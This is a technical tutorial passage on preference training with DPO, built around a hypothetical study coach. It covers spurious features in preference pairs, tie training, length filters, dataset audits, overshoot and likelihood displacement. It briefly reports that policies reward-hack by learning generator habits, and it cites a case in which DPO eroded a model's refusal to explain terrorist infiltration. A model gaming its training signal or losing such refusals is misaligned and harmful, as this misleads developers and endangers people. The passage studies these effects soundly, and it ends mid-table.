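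The method of Geng and colleagues, in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one every rejected response, is especially exposed to this problem. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature identifies the chosen response when two fixed models write the pairs independently:

```
accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · | p_c − p_r |
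```

Here p_c and p_r are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. When the stock opening appears in 80% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones, someone who looked only at the opening, and guessed when both responses or neither had it, would pick the chosen response in 85% of pairs. Writing more pairs doesn't change this figure.

Differences between chosen and rejected responses can also cancel out in an overall figure that combines topics. For example, the chosen responses may use more lists than the rejected ones in conversations about exam planning and fewer in conversations about essays. The policy can still learn both patterns, because its responses depend on the conversation it is given.

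To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset for the open model OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked replies from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the replies with those of a single pair of models, and always treated the larger model's reply as chosen. They ran DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 preference pairs each, using a version of the loss that divides each reply's log-probability by its length in tokens. They evaluated the results on seven benchmarks covering truthfulness, science questions, mathematics, code and following precise instructions.

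Curci and colleagues first trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The judge-ranked data raised each model's average score by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B raised the average for three models by at most 1.6 points and lowered it for the other three by up to 3.0. They then trained four of the six models on pairs from other generators and on two larger pools without a judge. The last column below shows the average gain for those four models.

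| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference, characters | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | 0.95 |
| Seven models, larger over smaller | – | – | 0.65 |
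| Nine models, ranked by benchmark scores | – | – | 1.01 |

The training curves did not show that the single-pair data would produce smaller gains on the benchmarks. Policies trained on it reached larger margins and ranked more of the training pairs correctly than policies trained on the judge-ranked data, with accuracies differing by about 27%. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policies raised their margins by learning the generators' habits. However, a judge's rankings are noisier than a fixed rule, so they would be harder to learn even if neither dataset contained unintended differences.

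Length alone doesn't explain the poor results, since the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length bias and still did much worse than the judge-ranked data. To look for other differences between chosen and rejected responses, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers to school mathematics problems. It used 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the marker before the final answer, but not length. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models, compared with 50% for guessing. They didn't remove these features and train again, so the link between formatting and the poor results is plausible but unproven.

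Using more models as generators should make each model's habits less predictive of which response was chosen, because the same model can write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another. Curci and colleagues sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark score and always took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Three of the four models they trained gained more from this pool than they did on average from a single pair of generators, while Mistral 7B gained slightly less.

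The evidence for diversity is weaker than that comparison suggests. The best single pair, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, did almost as well as the pool of nine. Much of the pool's advantage came from IFEval, an instruction-following test, where Qwen1.5 4B went from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 9.11. IFEval was one of the three benchmarks that determined the tiers, so the pool may have helped because its chosen responses followed instructions better.

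Using a single pair of models to write the responses can also work well. Olmo 3 reports that pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 51.9 to 57.6, compared with 55.5 for the project's older judge-ranked data. Mixing these pairs with new judge-ranked ones raised the average to 60.4. Differences between the two models' habits evidently don't always outweigh the difference in quality.

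Because a scripted failure doesn't require a weaker model, the coach's developer can toss a coin for each conversation to decide which of two models writes the chosen response and which writes the rejected one. Curci and colleagues didn't have this option. Each model's habits then appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses within every topic. Differences caused by the two prompts remain, so keeping their wording similar still matters.

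### Adding ties

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and add new ones called ties. In a tie, both responses meet the criterion equally well but differ in the unintended feature, and a coin toss decides which is labeled chosen. For example, one response might be the coach's photosynthesis reply, and the other the same reply with "That's really common" in place of its usual opening.

Because the labels are random, ties add nothing to the average difference. They still have an effect if the policy already favors the opening. The factor σ(−margin) gives more weight to the ties that the policy ranks wrongly than to those it ranks correctly, so the net push is back toward indifference. In the log-linear model, and under simplifying assumptions about how the unintended features vary, Moya and colleagues show that ties reduce the unintended weights to at most this fraction of their former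 size:

```
α / ( α + (1 − α) · r )
```

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and r is the ratio of the average squared difference in the unintended features among ties to that among ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the data are ties and r is 1, the fraction is 0.75. If r is 5, it is 0.375, so ties help more when they differ more in the unintended features.

To test this, they trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Attributes such as lobby size and year of renovation did not affect quality but correlated with it in the training data. The table shows how often the model preferred the better hotel.

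| Irrelevant attributes in the test | DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Go together with quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Are unrelated to quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Go against quality | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties improved results in both changed tests without worsening them in the original one. But the model did better when the irrelevant attributes were misleading than when they were uninformative. Relying less on those attributes shouldn't by itself produce that difference, so either the ties overcorrected or the two tests differ in difficulty.

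Ties cost training time, and many of them achieve little. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a tie has no effect when the policy is already indifferent between its two responses. They therefore use this procedure:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
2. Create a pool of possible ties by changing only the unintended features of the chosen responses.
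3. Compute the trained model's margin on each tie and keep those with the largest margins in either direction.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, using a similar hotel task and a second task with pairs of safe and unsafe replies. In the second task, the safe reply was always the better one, but it usually had more emojis than the unsafe reply in training and fewer in the test. Each tied pair consisted of a safe reply and a copy of it without emojis. The results below are for tests in which the unintended features were misleading.

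| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The model did better with 300 selected ties on hotels and 500 on emojis than with 750 random ones. A more elaborate selection rule, which estimates how each tie would change the trained weights, did no better than selecting by the margins. Selection helps less as the selected set approaches the whole pool, so it matters most when the training budget is small.

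In these experiments, the researchers planted the unintended features and knew how to change them. A developer has to find such features first, then confirm that the two responses in a tie are equally good. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a discussion of the method, acknowledges that ties can't correct errors in the check used to call two responses equal. If the coach's judge overrates warm replies, for example, it will accept ties in which the warmer response is worse.

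Ties are suitable only for features the coach should ignore. If length is an unintended difference in the engagement pairs, both responses in a tie should be 45 to 75 words long. A tie between a 60-word reply and a padded 108-word one would weaken the training on conciseness.

### Length filters

Large recipes more often deal with length differences by dropping pairs. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratio of token lengths exceeded 1.5 from both their helpfulness and safety data. They had told the judge to ignore differences in reasoning length, so the filter was meant to limit bias from the length of the final answers.

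Olmo 3 set a fixed token limit on the length difference between chosen and rejected responses for the version of the model that answers without lengthy reasoning. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers trained models on datasets with several limits and kept the best-scoring model at each limit. They chose among these by trying them out informally and comparing their scores with the length of their replies. The final recipe allows a difference of at most 100 tokens in ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations.

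This made the model's replies much shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics, where long answers help. The developers accepted the loss because their informal tests almost always favored the model with shorter replies. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version that had started from shorter replies also scored higher. The developers suggest that a model with concise replies better uses the 8,000 tokens available for each answer in that stage.

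These limits would do little to prevent length bias in the coach's engagement pairs. A 58-word chosen response and a 70-word rejected one differ by about 16 tokens and have a ratio of 1.2, so they pass both filters. The filters limit the size of each difference but not its direction, so if the shorter response is chosen in nearly every such pair, the dataset still teaches brevity. In the conciseness pairs, the ratio limit would remove the 108-word padded reply, even though that reply is meant to be too long.

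It is better to control length while writing the responses, for instance by keeping each rewrite close to the original length, as in StageWell. For engagement pairs, the developer could also randomly draw a separate target length between 45 and 75 words for each response. If the models keep to their targets, neither the chosen nor the rejected responses would be systematically shorter.

### Auditing the dataset

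An audit looks for any feature, other than the criterion, that identifies the chosen response. It takes a few minutes on a laptop and doesn't require training the coach.

1. Calculate how often the chosen response is shorter and the median difference in words.
2. List the most common openings and three-word phrases on each side, and compare how often they occur.
3. Count lists, bold text, exclamation marks and other formatting.
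4. Train a classifier on these features and test it on conversations it hasn't seen.
5. Repeat each step separately for every topic and every way of producing the pairs.

The classifier's features must exclude the difference that the criterion is meant to create. This means leaving out question marks and the wording of the last sentence for engagement pairs that differ in the closing question, and leaving out length for conciseness pairs. The Python code below covers the fourth step. Each entry in `pairs` contains a conversation number, a chosen response and a rejected response.

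```
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupKFold, cross_val_score
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

def features(reply):
    text = reply.lower()
    return np.array([
        len(text.split()),
        text.count("!"),
        text.count("**"),
        text.count("\n- "),
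        text.startswith("that's really common"),
        "don't worry" in text,
    ], dtype=float)

ids, chosen, rejected = zip(*pairs)
diff = np.array([features(c) - features(r)
                 for c, r in zip(chosen, rejected)])

# Flip half the pairs so that the order gives nothing away
sign = np.random.default_rng(0).choice([-1, 1], len(diff))
X, y = diff * sign[:, None], sign == 1

model = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(with_mean=False),
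                      LogisticRegression(fit_intercept=False))
print(cross_val_score(model, X, y, groups=ids,
                      cv=GroupKFold(5)).mean())
```

Suppose the coach's developer has 2,000 engagement pairs. In half of them a model made the rejected response by editing the chosen one, and in the other half a second model wrote it from scratch. Every response has between 45 and 75 words, and the judge has confirmed that each rejected response fails on engagement alone. The audit gives these results:

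| Measure | Edited pairs | Pairs written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is shorter | 76% | 94% |
| Median difference in length | 3 words | 12 words |
| "Don't worry" in chosen / rejected responses | 3% / 3% | 2% / 24% |
| Classifier accuracy | 76% | 95% |
| Classifier accuracy without length | 51% | 64% |

The chosen response is the shorter one in 85% of pairs across the whole set, so training on these pairs also encourages brevity. If the trained coach then writes shorter replies, the developer can't assume the conciseness pairs alone caused the change.

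The pairs written from scratch are the larger problem. In the log-linear model, the initial push depends on the average difference, so a gap of 12 words matters about four times as much as a gap of 3. The chosen and rejected responses in these pairs also differ in their use of "don't worry". By the formula of Curci and colleagues, that difference alone would identify the chosen response in 61% of pairs. The classifier reaches 64% without length, so other features add only a little. In the edited pairs, its accuracy without length is 51%. Guessing on 1,000 pairs would usually give between 47% and 53%, so the features the classifier used show no sign of a habit other than length.

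Dropping pairs until the chosen response is shorter in half of them would leave only 600 of the 2,000. The developer would do better to write the second group again, with random length targets and with the two models alternating between writing the chosen and rejected responses. For the edited pairs, it may be enough to give the editing model the exact word count of the chosen response. The share of shorter chosen responses doesn't have to be exactly 50%. In the judge-ranked data that worked well for Curci and colleagues, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs.

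The classifier can detect only the features on its list. Reading 50 pairs with the last sentence of each response covered may reveal others. If a reader can still guess which response was chosen, the feature they relied on should go on the list before the next audit.

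## Why training overshoots a target or lowers both responses

When a 60-word reply is chosen over a 120-word one, DPO makes shorter replies more likely, but the pair doesn't set 60 words as the target. The loss can also keep falling while the chosen response becomes less likely. Both problems are easy to miss because the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows in either case.

### A direction without a target

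Geng and colleagues tested this with bold headings instead of length. They added a request for bolded sections to prompts from an existing training set and had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of these sections. A program checked the count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the bolded sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections after training |
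|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |

DPO on pairs with three sections in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised the average to 81 sections, even though the untrained model already wrote about twice as many sections as the chosen responses contained. In one sample answer, the trained model put almost every word in bold. Pairs with three sections on each side changed almost nothing, so the one-section difference caused the effect. SFT on two or three sections moved the average toward the number in the examples. SFT on nine sections overshot, so SFT doesn't always match its examples either, though a few answers with very many sections could account for much of that average.

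The researchers probably made the overshoot larger by how they chose their settings. They tried several learning rates and two values of beta, then kept the settings that did best on a validation set. Since they had defined quality as the number of sections, these were presumably the settings that produced the most sections. A developer who chose the coach's settings to get the shortest replies would make the same mistake.

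*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) helps explain why the push continues. In its analysis, a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than the policy's current margins predict. A response with three sections wins every time, and no finite margin predicts a 100% win rate, so the push weakens but never ends. This alone would favor only responses with three sections. The network evidently learned the more general rule that more sections are better and applied it to section counts that never appeared in the data.

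The same can happen with length. Suppose the coach writes replies of only three lengths, and training multiplies the probability of each by e^(−w · words), where w grows during training.

| w | 20 words | 60 words | 120 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1% | 37% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 78% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The share of 60-word replies doubles and then collapses, although every pair in the data chose 60 words over 120. In the real coach, the padding would probably disappear first, then the explanation of why rereading doesn't work, and finally most of the advice:

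> Close the book and list the inputs. Which ones do you know?

A judge might still pass this reply for engagement. Training can also overshoot on engagement. If every chosen response has one question and every rejected response has none, the coach may learn to ask three questions in a single response.

### Rejecting replies that are too short as well

The obvious remedy is to pair the 60-word chosen response with a 120-word rejected response in some pairs and a 20-word one in others. The differences in length then largely cancel, and the only consistent difference is that the chosen response is closer to 60 words. The network has to learn closeness to 60 words as a separate feature.

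Equal numbers of pairs with 120-word and 20-word rejected responses don't balance exactly. The 60-word chosen response is 60 words shorter than the long ones and 40 words longer than the short ones, so it is 10 words shorter on average. Three 20-word rejected responses for every two 120-word ones would bring the average difference to zero, as would equal numbers of 20-word and 100-word ones. But if the network represents length by ratios, 20 words is further from 60 than 120 is, so equal numbers of 20-word and 120-word responses already favor longer replies slightly. The developer therefore has to check the lengths the trained coach produces.

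The untrained coach almost never writes 20-word replies, so there is little for these pairs to train away. But if the policy starts to favor brevity, it ranks the 20-word replies too high, and the factor σ(−margin) gives these pairs more weight, which counteracts the shift toward brevity.

Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, tried both balanced and unbalanced pairs. They trained Qwen3-VL models to describe photographs using prompts that requested a length (10–14 or 20–24 words), vocabulary, and grammar. After SFT, they ran DPO on pairs in which the rejected response broke exactly one of these three requests. In one experiment, 164 rejected responses were too short and 60 were too long. In another, there were 112 of each. The table shows how many descriptions came within two words of the requested range.

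| Model size | SFT only | DPO, mostly too-short rejections | DPO, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| 8B | 95.0% | 86.0% | 92.6% |
| 32B | 96.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |

When most rejected responses were too short, the 32B model's descriptions became longer and its compliance fell. Using equal numbers of too-short and too-long rejections prevented most of the damage in the two larger models, but DPO hardly improved on SFT. The balance may not fully explain the difference, because the two datasets also differed in their vocabulary pairs and the researchers trained each model only once.

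SFT also produced most of the improvement in their main experiment, which used better training descriptions and balanced pairs. The 32B model's length compliance rose from 53.1% to 97.8% with SFT, and it was 97.2% after DPO. The improvement didn't transfer well to new length ranges. When the prompt asked for 15–20 or 30–40 words, the 32B model exceeded the range in 744 of 800 descriptions before training, 628 after SFT and 661 after DPO.

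A simple software rule helped more than training there. It ended each description at the first sentence that brought it to both the minimum length and the requested number of sentences. This raised the share of the 32B model's descriptions that met all three requests from 10.5% to 37.3%. The rule would work badly for the coach, whose closing question would often be cut off.

### Putting the target in the prompt

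Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, also found that most of the improvement came from imitating example responses. They added a required length to each prompt, such as a number of characters or seconds of speech, and set it to the length of the example response. SFT reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average deviation from the target from 108% to 6.05%. Further training with DPO reduced it to 4.64% but made the model worse at meeting character counts and speaking times. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, reached 3.12%. The trained models didn't learn to meet targets given in words, which they hadn't been trained on.

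*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds a maximum length to the prompts of ordinary preference pairs. If the preferred response exceeds the limit and the rejected one doesn't, the rejected response becomes the preferred one, so the policy can't do well by always favoring longer or shorter responses. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit in 65.8% of its answers after standard DPO and in 7.1% after DPO with the added limits. All the limits were maximums, so the test wouldn't count an answer as a failure for being too short.

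Some of the coach's prompts could ask for 45 to 75 words and others for 100 to 130. A 60-word reply would be the chosen response to prompts of the first kind and a rejected response to prompts of the second. The length instruction would have to stay in the prompt after release.

Preference pairs can also teach a length range without covering a wide variety of lengths. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro revised its answers until they fell within a range such as 400 to 600 words. Each revised answer became the chosen response, and the first attempt became the rejected one. The researchers then trained only the internal representation of one new word in Gemma 2B. Adding that word to a prompt helped Gemma write answers within the range, which it had failed to do when prompted with the range alone. Training so few parameters may have limited the overshoot.

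In reinforcement learning, the reward can include the target directly. *LARFT* (2026) uses a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on how far a response's word count is from the requested one. A reply that overshoots loses reward, so training pushes replies to be shorter once they exceed the requested length.

None of these studies used DPO to teach an unstated target of 60 words, so the best way to train the coach is uncertain. A sensible order is to fine-tune it on 60-word replies first, then run DPO with rejected responses both shorter and longer than that.

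### When both responses become less likely

In the earlier example, with beta at 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 5. If they had instead fallen by 3 and 10, the margin would still be 0.7 and the loss would be the same, but the chosen response would have become about 20 times less likely. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

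Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show when a single small training step has this effect. Let g_w and g_l be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen and rejected responses more probable. Then, up to a shared positive factor,

```
change in log π(y_w)  =  |g_w|² − g_w · g_l
change in log π(y_l)  =  g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

difference            =  |g_w − g_l|²
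```

The difference can't be negative, so the step never reduces the margin. But the chosen response becomes less likely if g_w · g_l exceeds |g_w|². Suppose |g_w| is 1, |g_l| is 3 and g_w · g_l is 1.5. The chosen log-probability then changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −7.5. The two responses are similar enough that training against the rejected one also makes the chosen one less likely.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that g_w · g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs in a common preference dataset. Edited pairs may be especially prone to displacement because their responses are so similar. The opening words they share cancel in the loss, so plain DPO doesn't prevent side effects on those words. It therefore helps to track the log-probability of the changed words separately from that of the whole reply.

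In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes through a small dataset and found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell, so other responses must have gained probability. Jian and colleagues argue that the gain goes mainly to responses that were already likely. In one test, they trained a small model on right and wrong answers to 11 × 12, leaving its most likely answer out of the data. Both that answer and the chosen answers became more likely, so the test doesn't show where probability goes when the chosen answers lose it.

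For the coach, an already likely response might be a long list of study tips that appears in none of the pairs. The consequences can be worse in safety training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites a case in which Gemma 2B at first refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO moved probability away from refusals, the model complied.

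Displacement doesn't always make a model worse overall. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO sharply reduced the probability of many chosen responses but still raised Llama 3 8B's score on MT-Bench from 5.64 to 6.51 out of 10. A particular 60-word reply can become less likely while other 60-word replies with good questions become more common. Examining the coach's own replies is the only way to tell whether this has happened or the coach has become worse.

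### Changing the loss

Several modifications to the loss make it harder for the chosen response to lose probability. Here, d_w and d_l are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began, and n_w and n_l are the lengths of those responses in tokens.

```
Added likelihood:    loss   = −log σ( margin ) + α · [ −log π_θ(y_w|x) ]

DPO-Shift:           margin = β · [ d_w − f · d_l ]

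Bounded DPO:         margin = β · [ d_w − log( λ · e^(d_l) + 1 − λ ) ]

Length-normalized:   margin = β · [ d_w / n_w − d_l / n_l ]
```

The table applies the last three losses to the updates above, using a chosen response of 60 words (about 80 tokens) and a rejected response of 200 words (about 267 tokens). Beta is 10 for the length-normalized loss and 0.1 for the other two.

| Loss | Margin if chosen rises by 2, rejected falls by 5 | Margin if chosen falls by 3, rejected falls by 10 |
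|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Length-normalized | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The added likelihood term is the SFT term that Maiya and colleagues used. It doesn't change the margin, but it penalizes the second update. It also supplies some of the target that the pairs lack, because imitating 60-word replies pulls the coach back toward 60 words. ORPO's good results on length targets fit this explanation, though Schenke and Baumann didn't test it separately.

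The drawback of adding an SFT term is that it can outweigh the DPO term. Cho and colleagues point out that the total weight on the chosen response's gradient is β · σ(−margin) + α, where α is the weight of the SFT term. With β at 0.1, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays the same. At the start of training, an α of 0.1 is already twice as strong as the DPO part, and an α of 1 is 20 times as strong. The policy then mostly imitates the chosen responses, including their habits. The developer also needs to know whether the software averages the SFT term over tokens, as some programs do, because averaging makes the term 80 times weaker for an 80-token reply.

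DPO-Shift slightly reduces the rejected response's influence through a factor f, set between 0 and 1. Lower values protect the chosen response better but leave more pairs ranked wrongly. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on two models. With an f of 0.9, Llama 3 8B scored 6.74 on MT-Bench, up from 6.51 with plain DPO, but Qwen 2 7B scored 6.73, down from 6.88. With an f of 0.5, both models did worse than with plain DPO. An f of 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text. Some of the 16 settings would probably have beaten a single DPO run by chance, so the evidence for better replies is modest.

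Cho and colleagues proposed bounded DPO, which limits how much the policy can gain by making the rejected response less likely. With λ at 0.5, the rejected response can never add more than 0.69β to the margin. In a single run of each method, bounded DPO raised Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score to 74.3, compared with 72.7 for plain DPO and 73.5 for DPO with added likelihood. A drawback is that the rejected response provides almost no further training signal once the whole reply has become only a few times less likely.

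Length normalization prevents a long response from dominating the margin just because it has more tokens. In the table, it gives the two updates different margins only because the responses differ so much in length. If both had 80 tokens, dividing by length would only rescale beta, and the two margins would be equal again. Length normalization therefore offers little protection for the coach's engagement pairs. It doesn't prevent overshoot either, since Geng and colleagues used it in the experiment that produced 81 bold sections.

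SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. On Geng and colleagues' best preference data, it averaged 62.4 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for DPO. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) used SimPO and always labeled the shorter of two sampled answers as chosen, whether or not it was correct. Pairs like these favor shorter answers without specifying a target length, and a different loss wouldn't supply one.

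Researchers are still working on displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), for example, changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. The coach's developer could start with plain DPO and add a small likelihood term if the chosen responses lose a lot of probability and the coach's replies get worse. The added term works only if the chosen responses are good enough to imitate.

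### Reading the training log

Most DPO software records the loss, the margin, the pair accuracy and a "reward" for each side. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The reward is beta times the change in log-probability, so at a beta of 0.1, a chosen reward of −0.3 means the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 3. The log doesn't normally include the model's current replies, which are the most important information, so the developer has to generate replies at regular intervals and measure them.

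Suppose the coach trains on 2,000 conciseness pairs, all with rejected responses that are too long. With 32 pairs per step, one pass takes about 63 steps.

| Step | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Pair accuracy | Median words per reply | Replies of 45–75 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 88 | 38% |
| 20 | +1 | −4 | 0.5 | 91% | 70 | 64% |
| 40 | 0 | −12 | 1.2 | 97% | 58 | 81% |
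| 60 | −6 | −25 | 1.9 | 99% | 41 | 37% |

The margin and accuracy are best at step 60, when the coach meets the length criterion no more often than before training. The log-probability of the chosen responses rises, levels off and then falls. Jian and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small language model. *ACPO* (2026) also reports it in a model that handles images and text, where the marked decline began after step 1,000.

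Different faults leave different traces:

| Fault | In the log | In the coach's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Both rewards fall while the margin grows | Possibly vague, repetitive or off topic |
| Overshoot | Often nothing unusual | Far too short, or several questions at once |
| An unintended difference | Accuracy near 100% very early | New habits, such as a stock opening |
| Rejected responses the coach never writes | Rejected reward falls steeply | Almost no change |
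| Too little training | Loss stays near 0.69 | Almost no change |
| Learning rate too high | Loss jumps, or both rewards drop suddenly | Broken or repetitive text |

None of these traces is conclusive. Accuracy also rises quickly when the intended difference is easy to learn, for example when the edit that creates each pair always removes the question.

High pair accuracy proves little because it measures only whether the chosen response gained more probability, or lost less, than the rejected one. A pair can count as correct even if the chosen response has become 20 times less likely. In *DPO-Shift*, plain DPO and the version with an f of 0.95 had almost the same accuracy on new pairs, but the chosen responses had a perplexity of 19.0 under plain DPO and 4.5 under the other version. For an 80-token reply, that is a difference of about 116 in log-probability. Held-out pairs made in the same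 way as the training pairs will have the same unintended differences, so testing accuracy on them doesn't solve the problem.

### Choosing beta and when to stop

A beta of 0.1 is a reasonable starting point for plain DPO. Length-normalized losses use much larger values, which aren't directly comparable. Geng and colleagues used 5 or 10 with such a loss, which for two 80-token replies is equivalent to a plain beta of about 0.06 or 0.13.

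Doubling beta hardly changes the size of the first training steps, because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradients. Beta becomes important as the margins grow, because a larger value makes the weight on each pair shrink sooner. If the loss is still near 0.69 at the end of training, the developer should first raise the learning rate or train for longer.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) describes a way to search for the learning rate with less computation. Chen and colleagues train only the last of the model's stacked layers, called blocks, at several rates. For a model with 32 blocks, they then divide the best rate by 32 if the software accumulates updates in 32-bit precision, or by about 5.7 if it applies them directly to 16-bit weights. This cut the computation by a factor of about eight in a search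 over 16 rates on Llama 2 7B. But they define the best rate as the one with the lowest training loss, which in the coach's case could mean the most overshoot. The method is useful for finding a range of rates to try, so the choice among them should be based on the coach's replies.

Few papers publish a rule for when to stop training. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* stopped once the loss had fallen by 0.2. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* saved the model every 200 steps and after each pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo compared the saved model's answers with others on 253 validation prompts, with and without length limits, and training stopped when the average win rate fell.

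Because the coach's run is short, its developer should save a version every ten steps. The developer can test each version on the same 200 validation conversations, which must be separate from the test set, and count how many replies meet each criterion and still give sound advice. In the example above, step 40 would be the best of the four points. The developer can then repeat the run with beta at 0.05 and again at 0.3, and compare the best version from each run. If two versions do equally well, the safer choice is the one that lowered the probability of the chosen responses less.

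## Tuning several qualities in one training stage

The study coach needs to be engaging and concise. The simplest way to train for both is to pool the two sets of preference pairs and run DPO once. Whether both qualities improve depends on the ratio of the two sets and on how much each set affects the quality it doesn't target.

### What a mix of pairs teaches first

Suppose the developer measures the average difference between chosen and rejected responses (chosen minus rejected) in each set, scaled so that the difference in the quality each set targets is 1. In the engagement pairs, the chosen responses are longer this time, because a question about the student's work takes more words than "Good luck", so the differences are +1 in engagement and −0.6 in brevity. In the conciseness pairs, shortening a reply sometimes removes the reference to what the student said, so the differences are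 −0.2 in engagement and +1 in brevity.

Every pair has the same weight at the first step, so in the log-linear model described earlier the first update follows the average difference over the whole dataset. If s is the share of engagement pairs, that average is

```
engagement = s · 1      + (1 − s) · (−0.2)
brevity    = s · (−0.6) + (1 − s) · 1
```

| Engagement pairs : conciseness pairs | Engagement | Brevity |
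|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 70:30 | 0.64 | −0.12 |
| 70:30, with lengths matched in the engagement pairs | 0.64 | 0.30 |

A developer who cares more about engagement might choose the 70:30 mix, but the coach's replies would at first get longer, even though 30% of the pairs train it to write shorter ones. With these differences, both qualities improve only if engagement pairs make up between 17% and 62% of the data. Matching the lengths of the two responses in each engagement pair removes the upper limit without reducing engagement.

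Later steps can correct some of the damage. After a step in the 70:30 direction, the policy ranks the conciseness pairs wrongly, so the factor σ(−margin) gives them more weight. If all the pairs in a set differed in exactly the same way, the log-linear model would eventually raise engagement and brevity in a ratio of about 4 to 3, whatever the mix. In practice the mix still matters, because pairs vary and training stops before reaching that ratio.

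To estimate the side effects, the developer can train a small version of the coach on each set alone and test both versions on both criteria. If the version trained only for engagement writes longer replies, the engagement pairs need revision before the developer adjusts the proportions.

### A trade-off in counseling

*Rolling With Resistance*, the source of the quotation rule for judges, contains the most detailed test of this problem in conversation. Chen and colleagues studied motivational interviewing, a counseling style for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client argues for staying the same, the counselor can fail in two opposite ways: capitulation (dropping the subject of change to keep the client comfortable) and confrontation (arguing, warning or giving orders). A good counselor acknowledges the client's position and keeps the possibility of change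 open.

A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 on two axes:

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the change | Argues, warns or gives orders |
| 1 | Drifts away from it | Offers generic sympathy |
| 2 | Keeps the subject open | Reflects the client's position accurately |
| 3 | Also opens a next step | Reflects the feeling behind it, or the client's freedom to choose |

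A good reply scores at least 2 on both persistence and attunement. Capitulation scores low only on persistence, and confrontation scores low only on attunement. The researchers call a reply that scores low on both "collapse".

They took 452 moments of resistance from transcripts of demonstration sessions and kept 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. They drew the chosen responses in every preference set from the same pool of good replies. The rejected responses were capitulations in one set, confrontations in another, and a mixture in the rest. Before training, they measured how often each of three models failed in each way.

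| Model | Good | Capitulation | Confrontation | Collapse |
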